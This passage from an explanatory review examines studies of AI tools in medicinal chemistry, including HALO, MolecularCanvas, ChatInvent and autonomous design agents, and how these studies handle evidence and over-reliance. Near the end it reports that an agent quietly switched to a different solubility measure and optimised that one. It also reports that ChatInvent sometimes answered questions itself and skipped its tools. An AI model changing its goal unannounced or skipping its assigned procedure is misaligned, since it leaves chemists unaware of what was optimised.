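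The participants may also have been unusually sympathetic. Three of the ten had taken part in the interviews that shaped HALO, and the researchers recruited others through the people they had interviewed.

### After a moment of insight

The chemists could press an "Insight" button in HALO whenever they thought of a plausible new explanation or direction. They pressed it 1.8 times on average, and at least one never did. Jeon and colleagues compared how the others created molecules before and after their first insight.

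| Average number of times per chemist | Before first insight | After first insight |
|---|---|---|
| Generated molecules with the model | 9.11 | 1.44 |
| Created a molecule by hand | 3.33 | 4.11 |

The model's share of these actions fell from 73% to 26%, mostly because chemists stopped using the generator. Manual editing increased only slightly. One chemist said generating more molecules at that point would have felt like starting again. Another couldn't describe the new idea to the model precisely enough and "preferred to take the lead".

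Jeon and colleagues conclude that a model should offer many ideas before an insight and interfere little afterwards. This is plausible, but people tend to explore early in a 30-minute task and refine their work towards the end anyway. The simpler system had no Insight button, so the study can't separate the effect of an insight from that of running out of time.

The chemists may still have depended on the model even as they used the generator less. One said that understanding the logic behind the model's suggestions had inspired new approaches. If that logic was wrong, the chemist could have carried the mistake into molecules they drew by hand.

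### Pointing at a molecule instead of describing it

MolecularCanvas lets chemists select atoms on a drawing of a molecule and label them "Anchor" to preserve them or "Avoid" to steer the model away from them, or attach a written instruction to them. The software records which atoms they selected, so the model doesn't have to infer which ring they mean. Chemists can also set target ranges for properties and mark useful features on other molecules as examples.

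The model, GPT-4o, writes a list of edits, such as replacing a particular chlorine atom with fluorine, rather than the new molecule itself. The software rejects edits that conflict with the chemist's marks, and RDKit carries out the rest. The list of edits is much more reliable as an explanation than free-form reasoning, because it contains the instructions that produced the molecule. But it doesn't show that replacing chlorine with fluorine will improve the molecule.

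In the user study's logs, software could carry out 95% of GPT-4o's plans, 57% of the resulting molecules were chemically valid and sufficiently different from one another, and 91% of those followed the structural constraints. It therefore took about two attempts to get one usable molecule. Chemists still needed to check that the molecules respected their marks, since about one in eleven of those that passed the first filters broke a constraint. MolecularCanvas helps by highlighting unmet requirements in red.

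### Evidence for a suggestion

To answer the demand for proof, MolecularCanvas attaches records from two public databases, ChEMBL and PubChem, to each suggestion. These include similar known compounds, their stage of clinical testing, laboratory results, patents and safety warnings. A chemist who learns that a closely related compound was withdrawn from sale has good reason to examine the suggested molecule more closely before asking anyone to make it.

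But the records mostly concern other molecules. An approved drug may be 80% similar to the suggestion but differ in the fragment that matters. A new molecule may have no safety warnings simply because nobody has tested it. The physicians in the dermatology study faced a similar problem when passages matched the topic of a question but did not settle the answer.

MolecularCanvas also retrieves these records after it has generated and ranked the molecules, so they don't explain how the model arrived at the suggestion, though they can still be useful as an independent check. One participant in the user study asked for such an explanation. Another said that adding synthesis routes could make the system useful in industry.

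Dong and colleagues didn't show the evidence to the people who would have to make the molecules, so we can't tell from the study whether seeing the evidence would overcome their reluctance.

### Twelve participants and two antibiotics

The user study had 12 participants, seven from industry and five students, with an average of 4.5 years' experience. Each spent up to 20 minutes on one antibiotic with MolecularCanvas and up to 20 minutes on another with their usual tools, such as ChatGPT, ADMETlab and ChemDraw. One task started from nalidixic acid, an early relative of modern quinolone antibiotics. The other was to redesign cefazolin to work against a wider range of bacteria.

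| Average rating, out of 5 | Usual tools | MolecularCanvas |
|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules efficiently | 2.67 | 4.17 |
| Expressing preferences | 3.25 | 4.50 |
| Using their own knowledge to guide the design | 3.17 | 3.75 |
| Getting chemically plausible molecules | 2.58 | 3.42 |
| Judging suggestions with evidence | 2.25 | 3.75 |

Participants rated MolecularCanvas significantly higher on all 13 questions. Two medicinal chemists then rated the final molecules without knowing which tools had produced them. They gave the MolecularCanvas molecules an average of 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for the others (p < 0.001), and agreed closely with each other.

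This blinded comparison is stronger evidence than the participants' own ratings, and it doesn't depend on a property predictor. But the experts judged the molecules only on paper, and their criteria included preserving the core and resembling known drugs, which MolecularCanvas explicitly helps with. Chemists also developed ciprofloxacin and other successful antibiotics in the same family as nalidixic acid decades ago, so the participants and GPT-4o probably knew what a good answer looked like, which they wouldn't in a new drug project.

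MolecularCanvas also ranks suggestions by property targets, structural marks and general rules for drug-like molecules, but not by whether the molecule would kill bacteria, which is the chemist's overall goal. The top-ranked suggestion could therefore be useless as an antibiotic.

The comparison with usual tools is realistic for someone deciding whether to adopt MolecularCanvas. But it is hard to tell from it why the system helped, because participants got marking tools, evidence, property predictions, a history of earlier designs and a single interface together. Dong and colleagues say that separating these effects would have required up to seven versions of the system and much longer sessions. The chemists they interviewed had complained about switching between programs, and much of the benefit may have come from not having to do so.

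### Whether chemists could reject a bad suggestion

Neither study deliberately included wrong advice or measured over-reliance. The chemists didn't submit a design before seeing the model's suggestions, and nobody synthesized their molecules afterwards, so we don't know whether the explanations helped them reject bad ideas or made them find bad ideas more attractive.

Encouragingly, ten of the 12 MolecularCanvas participants described comparing several candidates instead of accepting the first, and seven described returning to earlier versions to try something else. But comparing candidates is a safeguard only if the information used to compare them is sound, and a chemist who chooses the molecule with the best predicted liver score is still relying on the predictor.

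Expert judgement may not compensate for this. In the study by Llompart and colleagues, four chemists each answered 11 questions about which molecule to test next, choosing among suggestions from a language model, suggestions from the design program REINVENT, and compounds from the real projects. They didn't favour any one source. This could mean that the model's suggestions were as good as the real compounds, or that the chemists couldn't tell from the structures alone which would work. Only laboratory tests could show which explanation is right.

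A company could afford such tests, but they would be expensive for many academic groups. At $2,500 each, making and testing all 140 molecules submitted in the HALO study would cost about $350,000. A cheaper experiment could use unpublished compounds with known results. Researchers could recommend some that had failed and some that had succeeded, give chemists convincing reasons for both, and count how often the chemists chose the failures.

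### Models in working drug projects

Chemists' attitudes to AI seem to be changing faster than the evidence that it helps them. In an interview with Drug Target Review, the researcher Srijit Seal says many people who dismissed AI agents as hype now want to know how to use them. Seal also warns that general-purpose models lack the specialised understanding needed to assess a compound or target.

AstraZeneca's He and colleagues describe ChatInvent, an agent the company has integrated into its drug discovery work. A chemist can ask, for example, for molecules similar to the leukaemia drug Gleevec but less soluble in fat. ChatInvent looks up Gleevec's structure, runs REINVENT to generate variants, predicts their properties and displays the results. It can also plan how to make the molecules. The chemist sees which tools it ran and with what inputs, so they can check whether it carried out the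 request correctly.

That record is useful because the mistakes can be mundane. During development, ChatInvent sometimes tried to answer structural questions itself instead of running the proper tool. It also cut off the ends of long SMILES strings, so the next tool could receive the wrong molecule. The developers fixed these problems with stricter instructions, newer models and changes to how its components exchanged information. At the time of the report, ChatInvent still struggled with long conversations in which a chemist repeatedly refined the results, the way the chemists in the HALO interviews wanted to work.

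The report gives no figures for how many chemists use ChatInvent or how often they follow its suggestions, and it describes no compounds that anyone made as a result. It is good evidence that a large company finds such a system worth maintaining, but not that the system leads to better drugs.

Small errors matter more when an agent takes several steps before a chemist looks at the result. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) raises the problem that a wrong answer can become the basis for the next decision. An agent can also change its goal. In one project that Llompart and colleagues replayed, the predictor could not reliably assess the kind of solubility the project needed. The agent switched to a different solubility measure, and its suggestions improved on that measure. A chemist might well approve the switch, but would have to notice it first. The system's record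 of every revised goal makes that easier.

Other developers have largely removed the chemist from the process. In *MADDIE*, Liu, Averly and colleagues (2026) tested an autonomous team of agents on 50 protein targets and judged its molecules by computed properties. They based the passing scores on approved drugs, which made some scores very lenient. A molecule could pass the heart safety test with a predicted 95% chance of blocking the hERG channel. *El Agente Fármaco* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) reports that an agent's molecules differed from those in an earlier expert-led project and had competitive docking scores.

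*Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, from the company molecule.one, reports that GPT-5.4 and the company's Maria AI chose a research area, proposed and rated ideas, and ran experiments in its automated laboratory. They improved a version of the Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that chemists use to join a nitrogen atom to a carbon ring. This laboratory result is more convincing than a predicted score, and a better reaction could help chemists make many drug candidates. But the result was not itself a drug candidate, and because the systems worked almost autonomously, it is weak evidence about what chemists gain from discussing ideas with a model.

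A company such as AstraZeneca could learn much more from its own projects. ChatInvent already records conversations, and the company could match them with laboratory results to find out how often its chemists accepted suggestions that failed. Finding out how often they rejected good ones would be harder, because chemists rarely make a molecule they have rejected. The company would have to make a random sample of those molecules, at about $2,500 each.
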